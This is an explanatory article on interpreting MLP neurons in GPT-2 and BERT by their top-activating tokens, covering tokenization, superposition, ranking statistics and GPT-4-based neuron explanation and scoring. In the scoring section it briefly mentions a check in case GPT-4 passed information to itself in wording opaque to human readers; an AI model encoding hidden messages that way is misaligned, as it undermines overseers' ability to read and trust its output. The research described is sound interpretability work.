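# Reading neurons in GPT-2 and BERT by the tokens that activate them, layer by layer

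## Neurons, tokens and layers in GPT-2 and BERT

GPT-2 and BERT are language models, which are neural networks that learned from a large body of text to predict words from the words around them. Google researchers published BERT in 2018, and OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019. Each model contains tens of thousands of small computing units called neurons. Training set the neurons' weights, and nobody chose what each neuron would do, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

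A common way to interpret a neuron is to run a large collection of text through the model, record how active the neuron is at each word, and list the words on which it is most active. If the list consists of month names, researchers might guess that the neuron has something to do with months. Some researchers study one neuron at a time, while others study every neuron in a layer and then compare layers, for instance to see whether neurons late in the model respond to more abstract properties than early ones. Both kinds of study depend on how the models split text and pass information from layer to layer, and on what the researchers mean by "neuron", which varies from paper to paper.

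### From text to tokens

Before GPT-2 or BERT processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. An entry in that vocabulary is a token type, and each appearance of it in a text is a token occurrence. A neuron has a separate activation for every occurrence, so it can be very active on one occurrence of "bank" and inactive on the next.

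GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built it by byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new one. Common words end up as single entries, while rare words stay in pieces. Without restrictions, the procedure created separate entries for variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", which used up space in the vocabulary. Radford and colleagues therefore blocked merges between letters and punctuation, but still allowed merges with spaces. As a result, the space before a word usually belongs to the word's token, and "dog" at the start of a text is a different token type from " dog" in mid-sentence. A list of a GPT-2 neuron's top tokens can therefore appear to contain the same word several times.

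*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 WordPiece tokens, in which two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". It also puts a classification token at the start of every sequence and separator tokens between passages. These special tokens have activations like any other, so anyone ranking BERT's tokens by activation has to decide whether to include them.

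Both models split some words into pieces, which can make a neuron's activations ambiguous. A neuron that activates strongly on "##less" may be responding to the suffix or to the whole word it completes. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measure each word at its last piece, which in GPT-2 is the first position where the whole word is available.

### The residual stream and the feed-forward block

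The model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers by looking up an embedding for the token and adding another for its position. BERT adds a third, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second passage. The vector then goes through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the earlier blocks.

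The MLP neurons are inside the feed-forward block. Write x for the vector that enters the block at one token position. A neuron has 768 input weights, w_in, and a bias b, and its activation is

a = GELU(w_in · x + b)

The dot product is large when x points in the direction of w_in. GELU is the function z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It leaves large positive inputs nearly alone and pushes large negative ones towards zero: 3 becomes 2.996, 1 becomes 0.84, −1 becomes −0.16 and −3 becomes −0.004. An activation can therefore be large and positive, but it never drops below about −0.17. The neuron then adds

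a · w_out

to the residual stream, where w_out is its output vector, another 768 fixed numbers. The block's whole output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus a bias. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the block in this form, which some researchers liken to a memory with keys and values. A neuron is then a pair of fixed directions, one that determines when it is active and one that determines what happens when it is. A list of top tokens is evidence about the first only, because w_out plays no part in the ranking.

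GPT-2 and BERT apply layer normalisation, which centres and rescales a vector, at different points. GPT-2 normalises a copy of the residual stream before each block, so the stream remains a plain sum. BERT follows the original 2017 transformer design and normalises after each addition, so "the sum of everything so far" is only roughly accurate for it. Both models use the same formula for a neuron's activation.

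GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, and BERT-base, the smaller of the two main BERT models, each have 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 36,864 neurons per model. The counts match because Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as OpenAI's first GPT so that they could compare the two models, and GPT-2 small is also that size.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a neuron can be split into parts, one for each earlier neuron, attention output and embedding. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, used this to test how many of the parts matter. In the GPT-2 family and in Qwen2.5, a newer model, they kept a small subset of the parts for each neuron, replaced the others with their average values, and found that the neuron's activations stayed close to the originals. The token's own embedding is only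 one of the parts. A neuron in layer 8 also receives what the seven earlier layers and its own layer's attention block have added at that position, and much of that may have come from other words.

### One-sided and two-sided context

In GPT-2, attention at a given position can draw only on that position and earlier ones, while in BERT it can draw on the whole passage. This is the difference between the models that matters most for reading a neuron's tokens.

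The reason is each model's training task. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token at every position, and access to later tokens would give the answer away. BERT was trained to fill gaps. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the token positions at random, then replaced the token with a special mask token in 80% of cases, replaced it with a random token in 10%, and left it unchanged in the remaining 10%. The model had to recover the original token each time.

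In GPT-2, a neuron's activation on a token cannot be affected by later tokens. Every neuron therefore has the same activation on "bank" in "She walked to the bank and watched the river go by" as in "She walked to the bank and withdrew some money." In BERT the activations can differ, because the model also uses the words after "bank". If a GPT-2 neuron does not distinguish the two kinds of bank here, this is no evidence that it ignores meaning, because the words that settle the meaning come after "bank".

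Devlin and colleagues measured how much the context to the right of a token helps by training a left-to-right version of BERT-base on the same data. On SQuAD, a test where the model must mark the answer to a question within a passage, the score fell from 87.9 to 77.8 out of 100. Adding a small bidirectional network on top raised it only to 84.9.

The prediction task also affects how to interpret a neuron's activity. At "bank", GPT-2 predicts the next token, so a neuron active there may relate more to a likely continuation such as "account" than to "bank" itself. BERT's input usually includes the token at the current position. But some of the tokens BERT must predict are left unmasked, so it cannot take visible tokens as given. Devlin and colleagues argue that this forces it to keep a contextual representation of every token.

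"The neuron's activation on a token" is thus shorthand for its activation at that token's position. The token often causes the activation, but the context can also cause it, even in the first layer, where attention comes before the feed-forward block.

GPT-2 and BERT also differ in vocabulary and training text, so not every difference between their neurons can be attributed to the direction of context. BERT was trained on books and English Wikipedia, whereas Radford and colleagues collected about 8 million web documents for GPT-2 and removed all Wikipedia pages. A study that ranks tokens on Wikipedia text therefore uses a source that only BERT was trained on.

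### Two things called a neuron

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for any single number in the output of any component. By that definition, a layer of BERT-base has 768 neurons, one for each number in its output vector. Ferrando and colleagues, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use the word only for the MLP values straight after the elementwise nonlinearity, which gives 3,072 per layer. Two papers on "neurons in layer 6 of BERT" can therefore describe entirely different values. It is clearer to call the 768 numbers hidden-state coordinates and to keep "neuron" for the MLP units.

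| | MLP neuron | Hidden-state coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Location | inside the feed-forward block, just after GELU | in the vector a layer passes on |
| Number per layer | 3,072 | 768 |
| Number in 12 layers | 36,864 | 9,216 |
| Possible values | about −0.17 and up | any, positive or negative |

There is a mathematical reason to prefer the MLP neuron as a unit of study. Suppose a network multiplied its input by one matrix and then by another, with nothing in between. We could rotate the intermediate vector, build the reverse rotation into the second matrix, and get the same output from different intermediate numbers. We would then have no special reason to expect any single one of those numbers to mean something.

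A nonlinearity that acts on each number separately removes this freedom. Take the pair (1, −1) and ReLU, a simpler function similar to GELU that sets negative numbers to zero. Applied directly, ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The choice of axes now changes the result, so training can favor lining up meaningful properties with individual neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of axes a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They add that a privileged basis is only a minimal condition for asking whether a single neuron is interpretable, and doesn't guarantee that it is.

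A trained model's residual stream can have a privileged basis, though in theory it should have none because every block reaches it through a matrix that could absorb a rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 hidden-state coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer. When they rotated the same vectors at random, the extremes disappeared. They ruled out layer normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They still suspected Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately.

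They also trained models with rotations built in, which removed the special axes from the residual stream, and these models performed just as well. So some hidden-state coordinates stand out, but the model does not seem to need them to. A token list for a coordinate may still show something real, but there is less reason in advance to expect that the coordinate is a natural unit.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

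Even an MLP neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to inputs that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers dispute how common these neurons are, and Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its standard examples.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. It holds that a model stores more features, meaning properties of the input, than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed in their 2022 paper that this can happen in a very small network. They trained it to compress five features x into two numbers and then recover them:

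h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important of the five, at right angles to each other. It represented all five when they were rare enough. Five directions spaced evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart, so if each has length 1, a feature present at strength 1 also registers at cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each of its neighbours. A negative bias followed by ReLU can remove this false signal. Rare features seldom occur together, so the remaining errors add little to the average loss.

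If a language model does the same with its neurons, many neurons will take part in several features and look polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. For example, if one feature raises two neurons by 2 and 1, and an unrelated feature raises them by 1 and 2, both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the features do not outnumber the neurons. A mixed list of top tokens describes only one neuron, so showing that the whole model stores information in superposition requires other evidence.

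### Why these two models

GPT-2 small and BERT-base became standard test models largely because they are convenient. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and BERT-base about 110 million, so both can run on an ordinary computer, and anyone can download the weights. Researchers have studied GPT-2 since 2019 and BERT since 2018, so new results can be compared with many older ones. Both were still in use in 2026, when Ait Hou and Hwa tested them and took their main results from GPT-2.

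GPT-2 and BERT are far smaller than current models, the largest of which have trillions of parameters. Even LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, or about 2.3 million. Many modern models also use gated feed-forward blocks, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. In these blocks, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, each computed with its own set of input weights. The product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so a reader has to check the neuron's lowest activations as well as its highest, whereas a GPT-2 neuron has only strong positive activations to check. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" through its negative activations, which a list of its highest activations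 would miss.

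## Collecting and ranking the tokens that activate a neuron

The code for listing a neuron's top tokens is short. The hard part is making several small choices, such as whether one very high activation should count for more than a hundred moderate ones. Different choices can produce different lists for the same neuron, and the finished list doesn't show which choices were made.

### Choosing the corpus

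A neuron's list can contain only tokens that appear in the corpus, so a sensible default is text that resembles the model's training data. For *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on a random sample of about 20 million tokens. They chose this model partly because its training data are public. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so researchers often use OpenWebText, a public imitation. BERT was trained on books and English Wikipedia, which are easier to approximate.

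There is also a case for adding other kinds of text. *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations* (Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda, 2021) ran BERT-base on 82 million sentences, with 40 million each from books and Wikipedia and the rest from tweets, film reviews, newsgroup posts and newswire. For one hidden-state coordinate in layer 6, tweets made up 82.2% of the 10,000 highest-ranking sentences, but only about 2.4% of the corpus. With books and Wikipedia alone, Oba and colleagues would have had to describe this coordinate from lower-ranking sentences.

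They also checked how quickly the lists settle. They fed 40 million Wikipedia sentences to BERT and counted how many sentences in each new batch of 100,000 entered a coordinate's top 1,000. They report that 96% of the list was fixed after about 2 million sentences, and suggest one could stop early.

A coordinate's list of top 1,000 sentences can be changing slowly and still be far from final. Oba and colleagues found that after the first 2 million sentences, the next 100,000 replaced about 4% of the list. This is close to what we would expect if the sentences come in random order, which is 1,000 × 100,000 / 2,000,000 = 50 entries, or 5%. In that case, the final top 1,000 are spread evenly over all 40 million sentences, so only about 5% of them appear in the first 2 million, and later sentences will replace almost the whole list. This may not matter if the new sentences resemble the old ones,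 which can be checked by comparing an early list with a later one before stopping. A few coordinates, including one with many top sentences about United States elections, kept acquiring new sentences at a high rate even after millions.

### Running the model and recording activations

GPT-2 can take up to 1,024 tokens at a time and BERT up to 512. Shorter pieces of text are quicker to process, but cutting a text short removes context that a neuron may depend on. OpenAI's *Automated interpretability* (2023), a collection of code and data on GPT-2 neurons, includes a list of neurons that are sensitive to truncation.

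In GPT-2, the first token of a text can attend only to itself, so activations at that position can be unusual for reasons that have little to do with the word. A common remedy, which Gerstner and Schütze adopted, is to put an end-of-text marker before every text, so that the marker takes the first position and every real word has something before it. TransformerLens, a popular library for this work, adds the marker by default, but the Hugging Face library does not. The same neuron can therefore have different activations on the same text, depending on the software.

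BERT's classification and separator tokens should stay in the input, because BERT always had them in training. But they occur in every text and don't represent words, so it seems best to leave them out of the ranking and report their activations separately.

The software must also compute activations with the same version of GELU that the model was trained with. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that it had used a faster approximation for its published GPT-2 data. In GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Errors of that size will hardly change a list of tokens with activations around 5, but they matter more for averages over thousands of weak activations.

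GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so 20 million tokens produce about 737 billion activations, which would take up roughly 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. They don't all need to be stored. Oba and colleagues used a priority queue for each coordinate, which is a list of fixed length that drops its lowest entry whenever a higher one arrives. Statistics on token types require only a running sum and a running maximum for each pair of neuron and type, and a count for each type. GPT-2 small has about 1.85 billion such pairs, so the sums take up 7.4 gigabytes at four bytes each.

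### Making a readable list

The simplest list ranks single occurrences of tokens by how strongly they activate the neuron. Neuroscope, a website Neel Nanda published in 2022, has a page for each neuron in GPT-2 and several other models. Each page shows the passages of real text that contain the neuron's highest activations, and the reader has to spot the pattern in them.

Repetition can spoil such a list, since web text contains many copied notices, menus and headings. Gerstner and Schütze let each text appear only once in a list, however many high activations it contains. The same licence notice can still appear twice if it occurs in two different texts. A stricter rule would compare the twenty or so tokens before each hit and drop hits where these match. Oba and colleagues describe one coordinate in layer 7 as responding to positive sentiment, because 80.2% of its top sentences came from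 tweets labelled positive. Yet the most frequent three-word pattern in those sentences was "Chapter Chapter Chapter", which probably comes from near-identical headings.

How many examples to keep depends on how they will be used. Gerstner and Schütze kept 16, which a person can read in a minute or two. Oba and colleagues kept 10,000 sentences so they could count words and parts of speech. A short list covers a very small part of a neuron's activity. If a neuron is clearly active at one position in a thousand, a corpus of 20 million tokens has 20,000 such positions, and 16 examples are the top 0.08%.

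A researcher also has to decide whether to rank word pieces or whole words. The model processes pieces, so ranking them needs no further assumptions, but a list of fragments is hard to read. Ranking whole words requires a rule for combining the pieces. Using the highest activation among them favours long words, which have more pieces and so more chances of a high value. Using the last piece's activation, as Ait Hou and Hwa do, avoids this. A simple compromise is to rank pieces and print the whole word beside each one.

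Each activating token needs to be collected with some of the surrounding text. One neuron that Nanda found through Neuroscope, in a one-layer model, is most active on " the" when it follows " love", apparently in comments on craft blogs. He could have learned almost nothing about the neuron from the token alone. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained very small models on simple children's stories and found that the models' MLP neurons typically activated on tokens that shared a role in the sentence, which is also visible only in context.

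The next few tokens are worth printing even for GPT-2 and similar models, because they show what the model had to predict. Gerstner and Schütze print two. They describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B with one group of strong activations that often fall on tokens such as "once". The pattern becomes clear because "again" follows, or plausibly could. A list for BERT needs context on both sides of the token. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, uses 24 tokens around the highest activation in one of its methods for turning examples into a written description.

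### Three ways to rank token types

A list of passages takes time to read, so many studies combine all the occurrences of a token type into one number and rank the types. The number can be the highest activation on any occurrence, the mean over occurrences, or the sum. These can give very different results. Suppose that a neuron has the following record on three types:

| Token type | Occurrences | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
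|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 50,000 | 4.0 | 0.02 | **1,000** |
| " bank" | 400 | **5.0** | 1.5 | 600 |
| " lender" | 3 | 2.4 | **2.0** | 6 |

Ranking by maximum puts " bank" first. The maximum helps find what can drive the neuron to its highest values, including tokens that matter only in one unusual context. But each type's rank depends on a single occurrence, and common types have more chances of a high value. Here " the" occurs 125 times as often as " bank". It might reach its maximum of 4.0 in 250 occurrences, all in articles about banking, and be zero in the other 49,750, which would give exactly the mean in the table. In that case the neuron responds to the topic of the article, and no ranking of token types would show this.

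Ranking by mean activation puts " lender" first. The mean estimates how active the neuron will be the next time the token appears, and it gives frequent types no advantage. People usually have this measure in mind when they say a neuron "responds to" a word. It is a poor summary when a word has two senses and the neuron responds to only one, because the strong and weak activations average to a middling value.

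Ranking by summed activation puts " the" first, with 62% of the total across the three types. The sum shows where most of the neuron's activity falls, which matters for how much the neuron adds to the residual stream over a whole corpus. But a very common token can rank first even if its activations are tiny. One way to correct for this is to subtract the neuron's average activation over the corpus from each activation before summing. If that average is 0.02, the same as the average for " the", the corrected sum is zero for " the", about 592 for " bank" and about 6 for " lender".

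The mean is unreliable for rare types, and for a type that occurs once it equals the maximum. Suppose that activations on each type vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of occurrences, so it is 0.87 for " lender" and 0.075 for " bank". The gap of 0.5 between their means could easily be chance. With tens of thousands of types, some rare ones will have high means by luck, and sorting by the mean will put them at the top.

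The usual remedy is a minimum count, such as 50 occurrences, preferably from several texts, since three uses of " lender" in one article are not independent evidence. A gentler alternative is to pull each mean towards the neuron's overall average m:

adjusted mean = (n · mean + k · m) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of occurrences, and k sets how many occurrences a type needs before its own mean outweighs m. With k = 20 and m = 0.02, " lender" falls to 0.28 and " bank" stays at 1.43. Both remedies can hide a neuron that is specific to a rare word. Detecting such a neuron requires more examples of the word, and at the rate in the table, 50 occurrences of " lender" would take a corpus about 17 times larger.

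### Averages in practice

Oba and colleagues ranked whole sentences by the average value of a hidden-state coordinate over each sentence's tokens. They then looked for common words, word patterns and parts of speech in the top 10,000 sentences. For one coordinate in layer 3, 91.7% of the words in these sentences were nouns, compared with 27.7% in the corpus. They named it a noun neuron, but noted that its most frequent words were names such as "william" and "john". The share of nouns alone doesn't show whether the neuron responds to nouns in general or to names in particular.

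An average of a few numbers varies more than an average of many. If the values are independent, averages over 4 tokens have twice the spread of averages over 16. Ranking sentences by their average activation will therefore put many short sentences at the top, even when a coordinate's activation doesn't depend on length. In all eight examples that Oba and colleagues list, the top sentences averaged fewer tokens than the corpus mean of 18.9. They describe one coordinate in layer 1 as responding to short sentences because its top sentences averaged 3.5 tokens, but some of that preference is probably a product of the method.

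A copy of BERT with random weights everywhere except the word embeddings served as a useful control. When coordinates were ranked by how strongly their top sentences favoured one part of speech, later layers of the trained model tended to be more selective. The random copy showed no such difference between layers, so the trend came from training, not from the ranking procedure.

The largest public source of rankings for GPT-2 is the dataset OpenAI released with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). It covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each. For each neuron, the dataset includes top-activating passages, random samples from several ranges of activation, a fully random sample, and a list of the token types with the highest mean activation.

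Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, used the lists of means and called the 100 types with the highest mean the neuron's core tokens. They have published a series of studies on the core tokens of the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. They measure how alike two tokens are by the cosine similarity of the tokens' input embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In their earlier studies, core tokens with similar, moderately strong activations were often unlike each other, but core tokens became more alike towards the top of the list.

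In their 2025 study, Pichat and colleagues tested a possible explanation, that the highest-ranking tokens belong to several of a neuron's themes at once. They defined a theme as the set of core tokens that a second-layer neuron shares with one of the ten first-layer neurons most strongly connected to it. They kept the 614 neurons that had enough shared tokens and compared each neuron's ten highest core tokens with its ten lowest. Average similarity to the themes was 0.427 for the highest tokens and 0.399 for the lowest. The highest tokens were more similar to the themes in 78% of neurons, as expected, but the difference was statistically significant in only 23% of neurons when each was tested individually.

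They also report rank correlations of about 0.8 between activation and similarity. They calculated these for an average neuron, made by combining 612 real ones rank by rank, which removes most of the variation between neurons. The trend looks real across neurons but is weak in any given one. The 614 neurons are also fewer than a tenth of the layer, and they qualified because their lists overlapped with those of earlier neurons.

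Averaging a neuron's activation for each token type is reasonable in layers this close to the input, where the activation still depends heavily on the token itself. In later layers, more of the neuron's input comes from other words, so averaging over all contexts discards more relevant information.

### Doing without a corpus

A corpus search can miss inputs that the corpus lacks, so some researchers have tried to infer a neuron's preferred inputs directly. The method that needs the least compute uses only the weights. For every GPT-2 XL neuron, OpenAI's data include a second ranking of tokens, by the dot product of the token's embedding with the neuron's input weights, after scaling by the layer normalisation weights. This treats rare and common tokens alike, but it leaves out attention and all the earlier layers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) extends the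 idea to context in the first layer of GPT-2 small. It approximates the attention patterns of several heads, then uses the weights and one sample text to find neurons that respond to the surrounding text.

Activation maximisation starts with some input, calculates how small changes to it would affect the neuron's activation, changes the input in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. For image models, this can produce recognisable pictures of textures and objects. The method is harder to apply to text because words are discrete, so an input can't change gradually from "green" to "red".

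In 2020 Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to get round this with a method known as Gumbel-Softmax. At each position the input is a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with weights

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The optimisation adjusts the scores z while the temperature T gradually falls. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at T = 0.1, so the mixture becomes almost entirely one token.

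Bäuerle and Wexler started from one of a neuron's top ten corpus sentences and kept the classification and separator tokens fixed. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 as the sentence turned into gibberish. Often, though, the method failed even to get back to the starting activation.

They found two likely reasons. For one neuron, the best word at a given position was "hands", but its weight in the mixture became very low early on, and as the temperature fell the method could choose only between "##pile", "##gas" and "##gles", none of which activated the neuron much. Another neuron was highly active on "for" but not on tokens with similar embeddings, so small steps didn't show which direction would increase the activation. The same method did fairly well at reconstructing a sentence from the activations of an entire layer, especially an early one, which suggests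 that the code was sound and the difficulty came from targeting single neurons.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the result be a real word. They optimised a single vector, placed between the two special tokens, and looked for the word with the most similar embedding. Their "neurons" are the 768 outputs of each layer's feed-forward block, so they are closer to hidden-state coordinates than to MLP neurons. They tested 77 in each layer, 924 in total.

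The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5. The best single word, found by trying every word in the vocabulary, produced 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimised vectors also did not resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, whereas "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". If 30,522 words pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest one to any given vector would have a similarity of about 0.15.

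Baeumel and colleagues then optimised for groups of outputs. For each of 100 target words, they picked the outputs most active on the word, either in absolute terms or relative to each output's own maximum, and searched for a vector that raised their average activation. The table gives the share of cases in which the target was the nearest word to the optimised vector.

| Outputs optimised together | 10 | 100 | 250 | 450 |
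|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by absolute activation | 1% | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| Chosen by relative activation | 0% | 48% | 67% | 65% |

They conclude that single neurons do not encode words, and that groups of 250 to 450 might. The experiment shows that the top word on a list can be far from the input that would activate a unit most, but it is weaker evidence about what the unit does in ordinary text. A unit with an activation of 1.3 on "bank" and zero on every other word would pick out "bank" perfectly, yet it would fail this test if some artificial vector could push it to 42. Baeumel and colleagues note that such vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network and would never occur in practice. They also tested words only in isolation, so they could not have detected a unit that depends on a phrase.

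The group sizes are even harder to interpret, because the target word determined which outputs went into the group. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. If every output responded to a random direction in the embedding space, unconnected with any word, the outputs most active on "crowd" would be those whose directions happened to point partly towards it. Optimising them together would move the input along the sum of their directions, in which the components towards "crowd" add up and the others partly cancel. The result would get closer to "crowd" as the group grew. The figure of 250 to 450 may therefore reflect how many numbers it takes to identify a word, and it does not rule out that some single neurons respond selectively to one word.

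## Describing a neuron and scoring the description

Unlike a list of top tokens, a description such as "financial institutions" predicts how the neuron will respond to tokens that are not on the list. If the description is right, the neuron should be active on other financial institutions in new text and mostly inactive elsewhere.

Researchers used to write these descriptions by hand. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) reviewed seven studies of feed-forward neurons, and in each group of studies people had searched the examples for patterns by eye. People find patterns easily, and any sixteen passages are likely to have something in common.

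Language models can be just as unreliable at describing neurons. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4-turbo's description of one GPT-2 small neuron is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's description of the same neuron mentions a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. Neither description has a score, so a visitor can't tell which is better.

A more basic problem is that a list of a neuron's top tokens includes only tokens that activate it. Someone who reads the list and writes the description "financial institutions" has not looked at the texts that mention a financial institution without activating the neuron.

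### Precision and recall

Suppose a neuron is strongly active 100 times in a corpus of a million tokens. Of these activations, 70 are on "bank" in the financial sense, 20 are on "bank" in the river sense, and 10 are on other tokens. The corpus contains 400 tokens that name a financial institution, including those 70.

Recall is the share of the neuron's strong activations that a description covers, which for "financial institutions" is 70 out of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of covered tokens that strongly activate the neuron, which is 70 out of 400, or 17.5%. Readers can roughly estimate recall from the top list, but not precision, because the other 330 tokens never appear on it.

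If we assume that "bank" occurs 120 times across all its senses, we can compare this description with two others. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Description | Tokens covered | Strongly active | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| financial institutions | 400 | 70 | 70% | 17.5% | 0.28 |
| the word "bank" | 120 | 90 | 90% | 75% | 0.82 |
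| any token | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100% | 0.01% | 0.0002 |

The last row shows why recall is not enough, since a description that covers everything has perfect recall. A common way to check descriptions is to show people the top examples and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, prove that this check is equivalent to measuring recall alone. For a neuron that responds to pictures of dogs and cats, they give "pet" as a description with perfect recall and precision, whereas "animal" has perfect recall only and "dog" has perfect precision only.

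### Explain, simulate, score

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method in which language models both write a neuron's description and test it. They applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 as both the explainer, which writes the descriptions, and the simulator, which uses them to predict the neurons' activations.

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random passages of 64 tokens from its training data. For each neuron, they picked the five passages with the highest single activations. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the explainer received some worked examples, then each passage as a list of tokens paired with activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10. It then wrote a short description of the neuron.

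Next, the simulator received the description and some new passages, without the activations, and had to predict a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The researchers averaged the eleven possible numbers, weighted by the probability the simulator gave each, instead of taking its most likely answer. If it gave 8 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the prediction was 6.8.

The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions s over all the tokens:

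r = Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (s_i − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are averages. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 0 score 1, since correlation ignores scale. Predictions of 0, 4, 4 and 0, which include one false alarm, score 0.58.

Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding test. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, let GPT-2 XL continue from there, and measured how far its predictions for the next token moved. The score was

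1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with the neuron's average activation)

so a description scores 0 if it does no better than a constant. This test is expensive to run. OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable substitute and used it for most of the work. The researchers also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, in case GPT-4 was passing information to itself in wording that meant little to a human reader.

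### How well the descriptions scored

Most of the descriptions scored badly. The mean score was about 0.15, and in most layers the most common scores were close to zero. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and a later count put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI's researchers said that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Some of the neurons they singled out depend on context. One is active on "had" only in hypothetical statements, and another on "together" only after "get" (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024, *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*).

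Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in early layers. Neurons in later layers may have no short description, or GPT-4 may have failed to find one. Descriptions written by people scored better than GPT-4's but still poorly, so GPT-4's descriptions were not the only problem.

A further experiment suggests that scores also depend on the choice of unit. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in the activations of layer 10, meaning weighted combinations of its neurons. They alternated between writing a description of a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the description better. They reported an average score of 0.718 for the resulting directions, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. High scores are expected because the procedure optimises for them, but they do show that GPT-4 could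 describe some directions in that layer well.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) offers similar evidence. It compares neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features were much easier to describe than neurons, even when the researchers kept only the most active neurons at each position.

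Better prompts made less difference. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain text followed by the most active tokens, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the average stayed around 0.12 and did not change significantly.

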